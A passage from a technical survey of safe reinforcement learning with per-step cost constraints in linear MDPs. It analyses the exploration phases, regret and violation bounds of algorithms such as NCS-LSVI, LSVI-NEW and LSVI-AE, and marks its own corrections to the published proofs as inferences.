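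The safety test is valid however short the exploration phase is, so ending the phase too early can increase regret but cannot make the learner unsafe.

### Why exploration stabilises the safe set

The random actions provide cost data in every direction of the hyperplane. Feature differences from all states lie in the same (d−1)-dimensional space, so observations in one state also improve the estimates in states the learner has never visited. The exploration phase lasts until the confidence width of every excess cost is at most ι/4.

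An action's upper cost estimate exceeds its true cost by at most two widths, or ι/2. Any action with a true excess cost of at most m − ι therefore has an upper estimate of at most m − ι/2, so it would stay in the estimated safe set even if the estimate rose by another ι/2. In the machine with the gap from 0.2 to 0.4, the widths have to fall to 0.04. The upper estimate for setting 0.4 is then at most 0.32, below the limit of 0.4. Before exploration, that estimate might have been 0.40, and a slight increase would have forced the learner down to setting 0.2.

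Only actions with excess costs between m − ι and m can still enter or leave the set after small changes in the estimates, and the segment condition covers exactly these actions. Suppose the best action under one safety test exceeds the limit of a slightly different test by Δ. As in the star-convex proof, the point a fraction m/(m + Δ) of the way from the safe action to this action would satisfy the new test. If that point lies beyond the available segment, the learner can instead take the action at the end of the segment, which has excess cost m − ι and also passes. Either way, the value changes only gradually, and the covering number has the same bound as for star-convex sets.

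The published proof gives this argument in one direction and omits the other as similar. However, a listed function with slightly different cost parameters may allow an action whose true cost is just above the limit, and the segment condition does not apply to such actions. Using a slightly stricter limit for the listed functions appears to fix this, because they then allow only actions that also pass the learner's own test. This fix is an inference and is not in the paper.

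The exploration phase is also necessary for optimism. The optimism proof uses a mixture of the best safe action and the known safe one, and this mixture could fall into a gap. After exploration, the learner can certify the best safe action itself if that action's excess cost is at most m − ι/2. Otherwise, the segment condition provides a suitable mixture.

When the best action lies exactly on the limit, Safe-LUCB needs an exploration phase of order T^(2/3). NCS-LSVI only has to estimate costs to within a fraction of ι, which does not shrink as the run gets longer, so its exploration phase grows only logarithmically with K.

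### How long exploration must last

The theorem requires

K′ ≥ max{(8d/ε²) log(dH/δ), (2d/ε²)(16β_c²/ι² − λ)},

where β_c is the cost radius. The left-hand term ensures that the random actions cover all directions, and the right-hand term that the widths fall to ι/4.

For d = 6, H = 3, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the coverage term is 4,800 × log(1,800), or about 36,000 episodes. This seems far more than necessary. The proof uses a concentration inequality for random matrices that bounds the length of each observation by 1, but every feature difference in this phase has length ε. If the bound is ε instead, ε cancels and 8d log(dH/δ) episodes, about 360, are enough.

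The accuracy term is larger and has no such easy reduction. With λ = 1, the cost radius is at least √d even without noise. For a margin of 0.4, where ι must be below 0.4, the accuracy term exceeds 718,000 episodes. Since costs lie between 0 and 1, the margin cannot be above 1, and for these values of d and ε the term exceeds 114,000 whatever the margin. (The proof also takes feature differences to have length at most 1 at this point, although they can reach 2. Allowing for this replaces the 16 in the formula with 64.)

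A small margin restricts both ε and ι, which makes exploration much longer. Substituting their upper limits shows that K′ must exceed roughly 32d³/m⁴. The following table gives the smallest possible values for d = 6, H = 3 and δ = 0.01, without noise:

| Margin m | Upper limit on ε | Coverage term, as published | Accuracy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.163 | 13,500 | 270,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.0204 | 863,000 | 1.1 billion |

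The proof shows that these exploration lengths are sufficient in the worst case. A learner may need far less exploration in practice, but the theorem gives no regret guarantee for a shorter phase.

### The regret bound

With λ = 1, the derivation in the appendix shows that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, all actions are safe and the regret is at most

K′H + 2H√((K−K′)H log(d(K−K′)H/δ)) + 2(β_vH + β_cH²/m)√(2(K−K′)d log(1 + 2K/d)),

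where β_v is the value radius. The exploration phase contributes K′H, because an episode can lose at most H. The rest has the same order as the bound for star-convex sets.

In the preprint, the value term in Theorem 5.4 has H² instead of H. This would make the bound grow like √(d³H⁶K), whereas the abstract gives √(d³H⁴K) and a factor that depends on the margin. The extra H appears to be a misprint, since the derivation ends without it. Roknilamouki and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings also has H⁴.

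That abstract gives the same formula for action sets with and without gaps and leaves out the exploration phase. This is correct for the growth in K, because √K eventually dominates a logarithmic term, but it is misleading for runs of realistic length. With margin 0.4 and ε = 0.1, K′H is more than 2.1 million for three-step episodes, and the bound is not useful until K is well above 718,000.

In the slides for their conference talk, *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safe Constraints*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues state the exploration term separately as order log(K)/(ε²ι²). They leave open whether the dependence on 1/(ε²ι²) is fundamental and list weakening the Local Point Assumption as future work.

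### The merging experiment

Roknilamouki and colleagues tested NCS-LSVI on the lane-keeping simulation described earlier, this time with another car on the main road. Episodes again have three steps, and the reward is the distance the car covers towards its goal. The learner controls acceleration in two directions, but how strongly the car responds is unknown. The learner must keep the car's sideways position between −0.3 and 1/3. The known safe policy holds the car at a speed close to zero, while the best policy accelerates and merges before the other car.

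A module trained in advance prevents collisions with the other car, so the learner does not have to discover how to avoid it. The module blocks actions that would bring the combined speed to between 1/16 and 1/4 at the first step, which creates the gap in the action set. In a plain-language summary, Roknilamouki and colleagues report that the system completed every route without a collision. The lack of collisions reflects the module, while the lane limit tests the learner's own safety guarantee.

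The experiments used an ε of 0.1 and exploration phases of 1, 300 and 2,000 episodes. The car stayed in its lane in all three cases. The paper reports that regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes with the 2,000-episode phase, and concludes that the learner found the best safe policy after enough exploration.

The longest exploration phase is one eighteenth of the 36,000 episodes that the coverage term requires and less than 2% of the minimum for the accuracy term, so the regret theorem applies to none of the runs. The theory predicts no violations for any K′, so their absence does not show that the exploration phases were long enough.

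The preprint's description of the experiment is also inconsistent, because it gives a total of 1,000 episodes but a longest exploration phase of 2,000. A run with that exploration phase that ended after 1,000 episodes would have taken only small random actions, and its regret would have grown roughly linearly. The reported curve therefore suggests that this run lasted longer than 1,000 episodes or explored for fewer than 2,000.

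The simulated car does not satisfy the Local Point Assumption as stated. Its six features are two position coordinates, two speed coordinates and two control inputs, and only the control inputs depend on the action. The features available in a state therefore span at most two dimensions, but the ball condition requires five. A two-dimensional disc should be enough for the cost estimates, because all feature differences lie in the same plane. The 2d in the accuracy term would then become 4, but with the same bound on the cost vector, the term would still exceed 38,000 episodes.

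The location of the gap also limits what the experiment can test, because the module blocks actions only at the first step of an episode. The covering argument concerns the value functions used as regression targets, which belong to later steps, so the gap cannot enlarge the cover that the proof needs here. The gap can still interfere with optimism at the first step, where the learner may be unable to certify hard acceleration or any intermediate action. The experiment therefore tests at most this second use of the exploration phase.

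Gaps also make it harder to find the best certified action. If the set has an arbitrary shape, a learner can't use the shortcut of comparing only the ends of line segments. Roknilamouki and colleagues replaced the continuous controls with a grid of spacing 1/8. Kitamura and colleagues list the method as computationally efficient in a comparison for finite action sets, where a learner can check every action. The ball condition, however, requires infinitely many actions. The number of points in a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a grid is manageable for the car's two controls but not for a problem with many controls.

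## When states can be unsafe or no safe action is known

SLUCB-QVI and NCS-LSVI both rely on a known safe action in every state. In some problems, certain states have no safe action, and the learner has to avoid them. Shi and colleagues address this case with LSVI-NEW, which still keeps every action within the limit. In other problems, every state has a safe action, but the designer does not know which action it is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2024) addresses this case with LSVI-AE, which sometimes exceeds the limit, but the total excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

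### Actions that lead to unsafe states

Suppose the machine has a third state, overheated, in which every setting produces vibration above 0.5. A cool machine cannot overheat within an hour, and a hot one can overheat only if it runs above 0.3 of full power. Running a hot machine at setting 0.4 produces vibration of 0.42, which is within the limit, but the next hour may then begin with no permitted setting. A learner that checks each step separately would accept this action. To be safe, it must keep a hot machine at or below 0.3 in the first two hours. In the last hour the usual limit of one half applies, because the shift ends before overheating matters.

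In Shi and colleagues' model, the cost c_h(s,a,s′) also depends on the next state. An action is safe only if its cost is within the limit for every next state that has a positive probability.

The model also changes how features describe transitions. In a linear mixture MDP, the features describe a state, an action and a next state together:

P_h(s′|s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a,s′), μ_h⟩, c_h(s,a,s′) = ⟨φ(s,a,s′), γ_h⟩.

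Here μ_h and γ_h are unknown vectors of d numbers. In a linear MDP, the features describe only the state and action, and an unknown measure μ_h(s′) links them to each next state. The mixture model needs more detailed features from the designer but leaves the learner fewer unknowns. Shi and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the reward function.

They reject the linear MDP, arguing that every state in it can eventually be reached from every other, so no learner could avoid an unsafe state. This claim is too strong, because a linear MDP with one coordinate per state-action pair can represent any finite problem, including a map with unreachable squares. But states do become hard to avoid when state-action pairs share a few features. With the machine's original features, the chance of overheating would be linear in the setting x, so if full power could overheat the machine and idling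 could not, every setting above idling could. The mixture model can represent the cut-off at 0.3 because φ(s,a,s′) can be zero for all lower settings.

The mixture model also appears to avoid the covering-number problem. When LSVI-NEW uses data from a past episode, it keeps the value function it had computed before that episode. The next state therefore had no influence on the function, and a standard concentration inequality applies. (This is an inference from the regression formula.)

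### Planning back from the end

A policy and a starting state determine a subgraph, which consists of the states the learner can reach at each step and the actions the policy assigns to them. Shi and colleagues assume that every episode starts in the same state and that the learner knows one safe subgraph, the seed. The learner therefore needs to know safe actions in advance only for the states in the seed.

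The learner also needs a list of the next states each action can lead to, but not their probabilities. If the list omits an unsafe state, the learner may enter it. If the list includes an unsafe state that the action cannot lead to, the learner may reject the best action forever, in which case its regret grows in proportion to K.

LSVI-NEW spends its first K′ episodes inside the seed. In each later episode, it works backwards from the last step and certifies an action at step h if

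1. the upper cost estimate is at most τ for every possible next state, and
2. every possible next state has at least one certified action at step h+1.

If every cost estimate is within its confidence width of the true cost, induction from the last step shows that every certified route is safe to its end. Shi and colleagues' Theorem 1 guarantees this with probability at least 1 − p for all steps of all episodes.

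In the example, setting 0.4 in a hot machine can pass the first test, but it fails the second in every hour before the last because it can overheat the machine, and an overheated machine has no certified setting. Such failures can spread to earlier states. If a hot machine could overheat at every setting, the hot state would also fail, and no policy would be safe, because even an idling machine can become hot.

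The second test also makes exploration harder. Even when every cost at the first step is known, the learner may be unable to take the best first action because it cannot yet certify the states that follow. LSVI-NEW therefore adds three terms to the ordinary exploration bonus. The first reflects the cost uncertainty of the current transition, as in SLUCB-QVI. The second reflects the largest cost uncertainty on any route from the current state. The third reflects the uncertainty of the episode's first action, which determines the states the learner can reach later. As written, the algorithm computes this third term before it has chosen the first action, so an implementation needs a workaround, such as separate estimates for each possible first action.

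### The Lipschitz assumptions

Shi and colleagues require star-convexity, as Amani and colleagues do, and add two assumptions about how quickly the problem can change. At each step, they take the distance between the best action's feature and the known safe feature as one unit. For any two safe state-action pairs at distance f, and a constant δ between 0 and 1,

- the rewards differ by at most δf times the best action's reward, and
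- the features of the pairs that follow them at later steps are at most δf apart, in the units of those steps.

The first assumption ensures that an action close to the best one gives nearly as much immediate reward. The second ensures that it also leads to similar future states. A fork in a road breaks the second assumption, because two almost identical steering angles can put a car on different roads. The learner might then certify an angle very close to the best one as safe and still lose most of the later reward.

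The second assumption cannot hold if taken literally. The best route and the known safe route are by definition one unit apart at every step, so the distance between them cannot shrink by a factor below 1. Setting δ = 1 removes this contradiction and seems to be the sensible reading. The assumption must also refer to corresponding continuations, since a single action can lead to several very different next states. These are inferences from the published definitions, and they affect only the regret bound because the safety proof does not use the Lipschitz assumptions.

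### The regret bound and its safety parameter

According to Theorem 2, LSVI-NEW has a regret of order

dH³√(dK)/Δc

up to logarithms, with probability at least 1 − p. The safety parameter is

Δc = τ − c̄⁰ − Δφ,

where c̄⁰ is the highest known safe cost at any step. The allowance Δφ is a limit on how much the cost of one action can vary with the next state. If c̄⁰ is 0.1 and the allowance is 0.1, Δc is 0.3. In the tight variant, where c̄⁰ is 0.45, an allowance of 0.05 already reduces Δc to zero, and the regret bound no longer applies. If the allowance is zero, Δc equals the safety margin m, and the bound has the same order as SLUCB-QVI's.

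The published formula for the allowance is very conservative. It multiplies L, a bound on the lengths of both μ_h and γ_h, by the greatest distance between the features of two possible next states of the same action. If the designer gives every transition its own coordinate, the features of two next states are √2 apart, and L is at least 1 because μ_h lists the transition probabilities of every state-action pair. The allowance then exceeds 1, which makes Δc negative for every threshold up to 1. The proof uses the allowance only as a bound on the actual variation in cost, so a designer who knows a tighter bound could use that instead.

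The proof must compare policies that may visit different states. Optimism in each state is no longer enough, because the learner may not yet be able to enter every state on the best route. Shi and colleagues therefore also show that the estimated value of a substitute state is at least the optimal value of the state it replaces.

However, the value function in this argument takes its maximum over certified actions whose features are close to the optimal ones. The learner does not know the optimal features, so it cannot compute this maximum. If it instead maximizes over all certified actions, the stated comparison of substitute states does not cover every state the learner may enter. The regret theorem therefore seems to need a further argument.

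The initial phase is also long. The theorem sets

K′ = 4βD√(HK) log(d/p),

where D bounds the length of the features in the value regression. A value function that equals H everywhere has expected value H, which requires LD ≥ H. Since β is at least L√d, K′ is at least 4H√(dHK) log(d/p). For d = 5, H = 3, K = 10,000 and p = 0.01, this is about 28,900 episodes, nearly three times the length of the run.

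### Tests with unsafe states

Shi and colleagues used the same values of d, H and K in a test on synthetic problems with a threshold of 0.5. They presumably used a shorter initial phase than the theorem requires. In their second test, a robot had to avoid rocks and cliffs for 100 steps on a map of 100 squares, and its motion could deviate from the chosen direction. They compared LSVI-NEW with SLUCB-QVI, UCRL (which ignores costs) and sMDP (an earlier safe method for deterministic transitions).

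| Algorithm | Average reward, synthetic | Episodes with a violation | Average reward, robot | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-NEW | 1.53 | 0% | 53.6 | 0% |
| SLUCB-QVI | 1.59 | 83% | 54.9 | 71% |
| UCRL | 1.78 | 91% | 59.6 | 81% |
| sMDP | 0.85 | 0% | 33.1 | 0% |

LSVI-NEW earned only 2% to 4% less reward than SLUCB-QVI and had no violations. SLUCB-QVI's violations do not contradict its guarantee, which assumes that every state has a known safe action. The results show that checking actions one step at a time can fail often when states are unsafe. Shi and colleagues did not vary Δc, so the results do not show how regret depends on it.

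### Learning without a known safe action

Wei and colleagues assume only that every state has a safe action, which the learner has to find. They subtract the threshold from the cost to get g_h(s,a), so an action is safe if g_h(s,a) is at most zero. Unlike in the earlier algorithms, the action set is finite and does not have to be star-convex.

The learner cannot avoid violations from the start, so they measure the hard violation,

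Σ_k Σ_h max{g_h(s_h^k, a_h^k), 0}.

For example, a hot machine exceeds the limit by 0.4 at full power and stays 0.4 below it when idling. If it alternates between the two for 100 hours, the ordinary sum of g is zero, but the hard violation is 50 × 0.4 = 20.

LSVI-AE stands for least-squares value iteration with aggressive exploration. It subtracts the confidence width from the estimated excess, whereas the safe algorithms add it. The result, ĝ, is the lowest excess consistent with the data. The learner takes the action that maximises

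Q_h(s,a) − Z_h max{ĝ_h(s,a), 0}.

The first term is the usual optimistic value estimate with its exploration bonus. The second penalizes actions that are almost certainly unsafe. An action that might still be safe has no penalty, so the learner tries it as freely as LSVI-UCB would. The weight Z_h starts at 1, increases by the size of each observed violation, and is kept at least roughly equal to the episode number.

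This exploration is aggressive because the learner tests doubtful actions early, and each test improves the cost estimates. The learner detects that an action exceeds the limit when the action's lowest plausible excess becomes positive. For an excess of e, this happens once the confidence width falls below e/2, which takes about 4β²/e² observations for a cost radius β. The violations by then total about 4β²/e, so smaller excesses lead to a larger total violation because they take longer to detect. In a run of K episodes, the worst case is an excess of about 2β/√K, which the learner may not detect at all. The violations then total about 2β√K.

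### The bound on violations

The proof compares the chosen action with the best safe one. With high probability, the best safe action has no penalty, because its lowest plausible excess is at most its true excess, which is at most zero. The chosen action has at least as high a penalised value, so its penalty is at most the difference between the two value estimates. That difference is at most H, so the chosen action's ĝ is at most H/Z_h. With H = 3, this limit is about 0.01 after 300 episodes. Since Z_h grows with the episode number, the limits add up to only order H² log K over the run. The true excess can be higher than ĝ by two confidence widths, and the sum of these widths dominates the bound.

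For linear costs, Wei and colleagues give a total violation of order H√(dK), both in the abstract and in Lemma 2. Their proof supports only the larger order dH√K. For each of the H steps, the appendix to Wei and colleagues' preprint bounds the sum of the widths by

β√(8dK log(1 + K/d)),

and β is itself of order √d. The last line of the proof leaves out this second factor. (The correction is an inference from their formulas.) The corrected bound is still smaller than √(d³H⁴K), the order of LSVI-AE's regret, by a factor of H√d.

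The method extends to nonlinear costs described by a kernel, with a violation of order Hγ_K√K. Here γ_K measures how much K observations can reveal about the cost. For a linear kernel, γ_K is of order d log K, so the violation is again of order dH√K up to logarithmic factors.

Like the regret bounds, this guarantee is informative only for long runs. Suppose the designer restricts the machine to a finite grid of settings, with d = 4, H = 3, K = 10,000, λ = 1 and p = 0.01. The published cost radius is then 9.7, and the sum of the widths can reach about 46,000, whereas running at full power throughout would produce a violation of less than 12,000.

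### The regret of LSVI-AE

Wei and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a regret of order √(d³H⁴K), up to logarithms. It contains neither the safety margin nor the multiplier κ, because the best safe action always remains available without a penalty and so the learner needs no enlarged bonus. Regret alone can be misleading, since a machine that always runs at full power earns more than the best safe policy and therefore has negative regret. Only the two bounds together rule out such behaviour.

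The regret proof has a gap similar to the one in the 2021 proof. LSVI-AE regresses on Q_h(s,a), where a is the action with the highest penalised value. That choice depends on the penalty weight and the cost estimate, but the published covering argument omits both. For example, suppose idling has an estimated value of 1 and no penalty, while full power has an estimated value of 3 and a lowest plausible excess of 0.02. With a weight of 99, full power has a penalised value of 1.02, so the learner chooses it and the state has value 3. With a weight of 101, full power's penalised value falls to 0.98, so the learner idles and the state has value 1.

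Wei and colleagues' proof bounds this jump by the distance between the features of the two chosen actions, then covers the set of possible features. But a feature is not a parameter of the value function. Two value functions with almost the same parameters can lead to very different actions, and can do so in different states.

A small change to the algorithm appears to close the gap. The learner could regress on the highest penalised value, max_a {Q_h − Z_h max(ĝ_h, 0)}, with a lower limit of zero. In the example, this value changes only from 1.02 to 1 when the weight rises from 99 to 101. With this change, small changes in the parameters produce small changes in the value, so a finite list of parameters is enough, provided it includes the weight and the cost estimate. The weight is at most about K, and this bound affects only a logarithm.

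The value estimates also remain optimistic because the best safe action has no penalty, so the regret should keep its order without star-convexity. This repair is an inference, not a published result. The violation bound does not depend on it if the learner keeps its value estimates between 0 and H.

### A lower bound and an experiment

Wei and colleagues also give a lower bound of order √(HK) on the violation. In their construction, each relevant state has exactly one safe action, which is the best one, and all others exceed the limit by 1. With d = 4 there are eight actions, so a learner that observes costs can find the safe one in each state after a few trials. Its violation then stays nearly constant as K grows. The costs are also not linear in the features. The construction therefore does not prove the bound for learners that use cost data.

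The dependence on √K nevertheless seems right. Suppose one of two actions exceeds the limit by 1/√K and the other is below it by the same amount. With noise of standard deviation 1, K observations are not enough to tell reliably which action exceeds the limit, so every learner has an expected violation of order √K for at least one of the two possibilities.

The experiment used a version of Frozen Lake with 100 squares, four moves, 15 steps per episode and 1,000 episodes. LSVI-AE earned about as much reward as an unconstrained learner, with much lower violations. A third learner, whose penalty weight fell after safe steps, barely improved its reward, and its violations were lower than the unconstrained learner's but not LSVI-AE's. The comparison supports counting only positive excesses, but it includes no algorithm with a known safe action.

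Each state-action pair had its own feature, so the feature dimension d was 400. The theoretical bound on the total violation is over 600,000, but the violation cannot exceed 15,000, because there were 15,000 steps and each could exceed the limit by at most 1. The limit may also have been lenient. Wei and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to hitting a hazard and −1 to a safe move. If the cost depends on where the agent lands, an expected cost of zero allows a 50% chance of hitting a hazard on every move.

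### Choosing between the algorithms

If every state has a known safe action, the designer can check each step separately with SLUCB-QVI or its corrected version. LSVI-NEW is appropriate when some states have no safe action but the designer can supply a complete safe route and a list of possible next states. The safety guarantee no longer holds if the route contains an error or the list omits a dangerous state. If the list is too long or the Lipschitz assumptions fail, the learner stays safe but may never approach the best reward.

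A designer with no known safe action has to give up the guarantee of zero violations. LSVI-AE makes the average excess per step tend to zero, but it does not limit the harm from any single action. This may be acceptable for wear on a cheap component, or in a simulator or on a test bench. Engineers could also use a simulator or test bench to find and measure a safe action before running one of the safe algorithms on the real machine. The safety guarantee would hold there only if the action had the same cost as in the tests.

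## Adding up the regret that safety costs

Amani and colleagues say that SLUCB-QVI's regret nearly matches that of the best algorithms without a safety constraint. This holds only if κ is a small constant and LSVI-UCB is the best unconstrained algorithm, and neither is true in general.

### The bounds on one scale

The table gives the bounds for linear MDPs in terms of d, H, K and m, omitting logarithmic and constant factors. The last two columns compare them with LSVI-UCB for d = 5 and H = 3, the values used in Amani and colleagues' simulations.

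| Result | Order of the regret bound | Multiple of LSVI-UCB, m = 0.4 | Multiple of LSVI-UCB, m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB (no constraint) | d^1.5·H²·√K | 1 | 1 |
| SLUCB-QVI (2021 theorem) | d^1.5·H³·√K/m | 16 | 121 |
| Corrected theorem (2025) | d^1.5·H²·√K + d·H²·√K/m | 2.1 | 9.9 |

The two safe rows are arithmetic from the theorems. The 2021 bound is of order κ·d^1.5·H²·√K. Since κ = 2H/m + 1, it contains a further factor of H/m, which the abstract's formula does not show. Shi and colleagues write the bound out with this factor when they compare it with their own. (The table uses the exact value of κ for the multiples of 16 and 121.)

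In the corrected theorem, the margin divides only the term for cost uncertainty, which is of order d·H²·√K. Roknilamouki and colleagues also divide this term by L, an upper bound on the length of the features. The table uses L = 1, the largest value they allow.

For m = 0.4, the safety term in the corrected bound is 1/(m√d), or about 1.1, times the value term, so the two terms together are about 2.1 times the value term. In the 2021 bound, the constraint makes the main term 8.5 times as large, because the theorem multiplies that term by 1 + κ, which is 17 here and would be 2 with the ordinary bonus. Comparing 2.1 with κ = 16 would therefore exaggerate the difference between the bounds.

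The average regret per episode falls in proportion to 1/√K, so a bound r times as high needs r² times as many episodes to guarantee the same average. A factor of 8.5 means 72 times as many episodes, and a factor of 2.1 means about 4.5 times as many.

The two bounds also scale differently with H and d. In the 2021 bound, the multiplier κ grows with H and does not depend on d. With 100 steps per episode and a margin of 0.4, κ is 501. In the corrected bound, the ratio of 1.1 is the same for any H. It falls as d rises, reaching 0.25 at d = 100, because the difficulty of estimating values grows faster with d than the difficulty of estimating costs.

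This improvement comes from the separate bonuses for costs and values. Repairing the covering argument in SLUCB-QVI but keeping its original bonus would not remove the factor H/m.

The constants can change the comparison considerably, and the constant c in the value radius is unspecified. With c = 1, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the full formula makes the safety term 0.9 times the value term at a noise level of 0.01 and 4.1 times at a noise level of 1. Even when the safety term is only a small multiple of the value term, the bound isn't useful for short runs. For the machine with margin 0.4, a noise level of 0.1 and c = 1, the corrected theorem guarantees a better result than permanent idling only after about 21 million shifts.

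### Why the linear mixture result needs its own scale

LSVI-NEW, the algorithm for problems with unsafe states, has regret of order d^1.5·H³·√K/Δc, where Δc is the margin minus an allowance for costs that depend on the next state. This looks the same as the 2021 bound, but the features counted by d also describe the next state in a linear mixture MDP. The machine has four features as a linear MDP and eight when translated directly into a mixture model, one for each pairing of an original feature with a next state, so d is 4 in the 2021 bound and 8 in this one. The learner in the mixture model also knows the reward function in advance.

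The right comparison is with an unconstrained algorithm for linear mixture MDPs, and Shi and colleagues cite one with regret of order dH²√K. They describe their own bound as nearly matching this one too, though it is larger by a factor of √d·H/Δc, which is about 17 for d = 5, H = 3 and Δc = 0.4.

### What a lower bound has to show

An upper bound proves that an algorithm loses at most a certain amount. It doesn't show whether a better algorithm would lose less, or whether a better proof would give a smaller upper bound for the same algorithm. Answering those questions requires a lower bound that applies to every algorithm.

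Pacchiano and colleagues prove one for a bandit with n separate actions, where the limit applies to the average cost of the learner's random choice. For n ≥ 4, noise of variance 1 and a sufficiently long run of T rounds, every algorithm has a regret of at least

max{√((n−1)T)/27, 1/(6m²)}

on some problem. The first term is the known lower bound for bandits without a constraint. It carries over because a problem in which every action costs nothing is a special case.

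The second term comes from two problems that differ only in the cost of action 4:

| Action | Reward | Cost in problem 1 | Cost in problem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (known safe) | 0.5 | τ − m | τ − m |
| 2 | 4 | τ + 2m | τ + 2m |
| 3 | 0 | τ − m | τ − m |
| 4 | 2 | τ + 2m | τ − m |

Any further actions are like action 4 in problem 1. (The preprint gives action 3 a cost of zero in problem 2. This appears to be a misprint, since the proof needs the other costs to stay the same.)

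In problem 1, the best policy takes action 1 two thirds of the time and action 2 one third of the time, so that its average cost is exactly τ. In problem 2, action 4 has the same cost as action 1 and a higher reward, so it should replace action 1. An algorithm with low regret on both problems must therefore find out which one it faces, and it can do so only by taking action 4.

The two possible costs of action 4 differ by 3m. With noise of variance 1, each observation of action 4 adds (3m)²/2 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how well the data distinguish the problems. The proof requires a total divergence of at least 1/2, so the learner needs at least 1/(9m²) observations on average. In problem 1, each observation loses 2 units of reward because it takes up room under the limit that action 2 could have used. The total loss is therefore at least 2/(9m²) on average, slightly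 more than the theorem states. For m = 0.05, the learner needs at least about 44 observations and loses at least about 89 units.

The proof has two flaws, neither of which affects the dependence on m. Its rewards go up to 4, although the problem definition limits them to 1. Dividing them all by 4 reduces the second term to 1/(18m²) and requires a longer run. The proof also describes action 4 alone as the best policy in problem 2, but a mixture of actions 4 and 2 gives a higher reward. Correcting this only increases the loss from failing to use action 4.

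The argument depends on the limit being an average. In problem 1, action 4 exceeds the limit, but the learner can still test it as part of a mixture, which a per-step constraint would forbid. The margin term in Shi and colleagues' lower bound comes from adapting this construction to a per-step constraint. Counting the tests as lost reward is doubtful in that setting, for the reason given earlier.

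Even if both lower bounds hold in full, they leave a gap below the upper bounds. In the lower bounds, the margin appears only in terms that do not grow with the length of the run, and not in the √T and √K terms. With four actions and m = 0.05, the margin term in Pacchiano and colleagues' lower bound is 67, and the √T term overtakes it after about 1.1 million rounds. Their upper bound is of order √(nT)/m, so a smaller margin raises it however long the run lasts. Shi and colleagues' lower bound would allow an algorithm that incurs a fixed amount of extra regret because of a small margin and then learns as fast as an unconstrained one, although they conclude from the bound that the dependence on Δc is necessary. They put the gap between their own upper and lower bounds at a factor of H²√d, but in a long run it is H²√d/Δc.

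### Why a small margin keeps costing reward

A simpler pair of problems shows that the √T/m dependence is real. The argument is a derivation, not a theorem from these papers.

A machine with one-step episodes produces output x at setting x, which ranges from 0 (idle) to 1 (full power). Idling has a cost of τ − m. In problem A, full power has a cost of exactly τ, so every setting is safe. In problem B, full power has a cost of τ + mε, so the highest safe setting is 1/(1+ε). The learner knows all this but not which problem it faces.

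After T rounds at full power, the average cost reading has a standard error of σ/√T. We choose ε so that the difference between the two costs, mε, equals this error. Pinsker's inequality, which uses divergence to bound differences in probability, then implies that the probability of any event differs by at most 50 percentage points between the two problems.

In problem B, a safe learner must stay at or below 1/(1+ε) in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. It therefore also does so in problem A with probability at least 1/2 − δ, although full power is safe there. It then loses ε/(1+ε) in each round. Since Tε = σ√T/m, its expected regret in problem A is at least

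(1/2 − δ)·σ√T/(m(1+ε)).

For example, let T = 10,000, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.5. The cost of full power is then 0.500 in problem A and 0.501 in problem B. With a margin of 0.4, the highest safe setting in B is 0.998, and the expected regret in A is at least 12. With a margin of 0.05, that setting is 0.980 and the expected regret is at least 96. A smaller margin increases the regret because the cost differs less between idling and full power, so a small error in the cost estimate causes a larger error in the setting.

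The same argument applies when the limit is on an average cost, because the average setting then has to stay below 1/(1+ε). It also extends to linear MDPs. Take d/2 states, each with its own two features, and let all of them be equally likely at every step whatever the learner does. Each of the dH/2 combinations of state and step then poses a separate problem of this kind, with about 2K/d rounds. Adding up the losses gives a lower bound of order

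σH√(dK)/m.

Up to logarithms and the noise level, the safety term in the corrected theorem is √d·H times this, and the 2021 bound is dH² times this. For d = 5 and H = 3, these factors are 6.7 and 45. They are the most that the algorithm or its proof, rather than the safety requirement, could contribute to each regret bound.

Part of the remaining gap may be unavoidable. In the construction, caution reduces the reward only in the current step, whereas the bonus allows for a loss of up to H. If the setting at the first step instead determined the probability of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 in every later step, the same uncertainty about the cost would reduce the total reward by up to H − 1 times as much.

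The worst case also overstates the effect of the margin on many ordinary problems. The unavoidable loss depends on the reward gained by moving from the safe action to the best one, divided by the best action's excess cost. This is the ratio of value difference to margin in the refined formula for κ. For a cool machine in the last hour of its shift, it is 0.667/0.4 = 1.7 with the wide margin and 0.2/0.05 = 4 with the tight one. The tight margin is eight times smaller, but the unavoidable loss is only 2.4 times larger.

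### Faster algorithms without a constraint

LSVI-UCB is no longer the best unconstrained algorithm. LSVI-UCB++ has a rate of d√(H³K), which can be improved only in logarithms and constants in the worst case. LSVI-UCB's bound is higher by a factor of √(dH), or 3.9 for d = 5 and H = 3. For a margin of 0.4, the corrected safe bound is 2.1 times LSVI-UCB's bound but 8.2 times that of LSVI-UCB++, and the 2021 bound is 62 times that of LSVI-UCB++.

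None of the per-step safe algorithms described so far reaches the faster rate. They keep two sources of excess regret from LSVI-UCB. One is the covering number, which raises the value radius from order H√d to order dH. The other is that LSVI-UCB allows for random variation of up to H in future rewards at every step, which corresponds to a total variance of order H³ per episode. But an episode's total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance cannot exceed H²/4. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance instead of the range, can therefore save a factor of √H. Shi and colleagues conjecture that it would reduce both their bound and the one for problems with only unsafe actions, but leave the proof to future work.

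Better value estimates would not remove the safety term. Suppose a future algorithm matched LSVI-UCB++ in its value term but kept the cost bonus of the corrected algorithm. Its regret would be of order

d√(H³K) + d·H²·√K/m.

The second term is √H/m times the first, a ratio that is never below 1 because H is at least 1 and the margin is at most 1. For H = 3 and a margin of 0.4, the ratio is 4.3, so the total would fall from 8.2 to 5.3 times the unconstrained rate. With a margin of 0.05, the ratio is 35, and the total would fall from about 38 to 36 times the unconstrained rate. When the margin is small, nearly all further progress has to come from the treatment of costs.

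The lower bound derived above limits that progress. If we ignore constants and the noise level, the bound exceeds the unconstrained rate d√(H³K) when the margin is below 1/√(dH), which is about 0.26 for d = 5 and H = 3. For margins far below this value, no algorithm that keeps every action safe can match the best unconstrained algorithm on every problem.

### Reward that regret does not count

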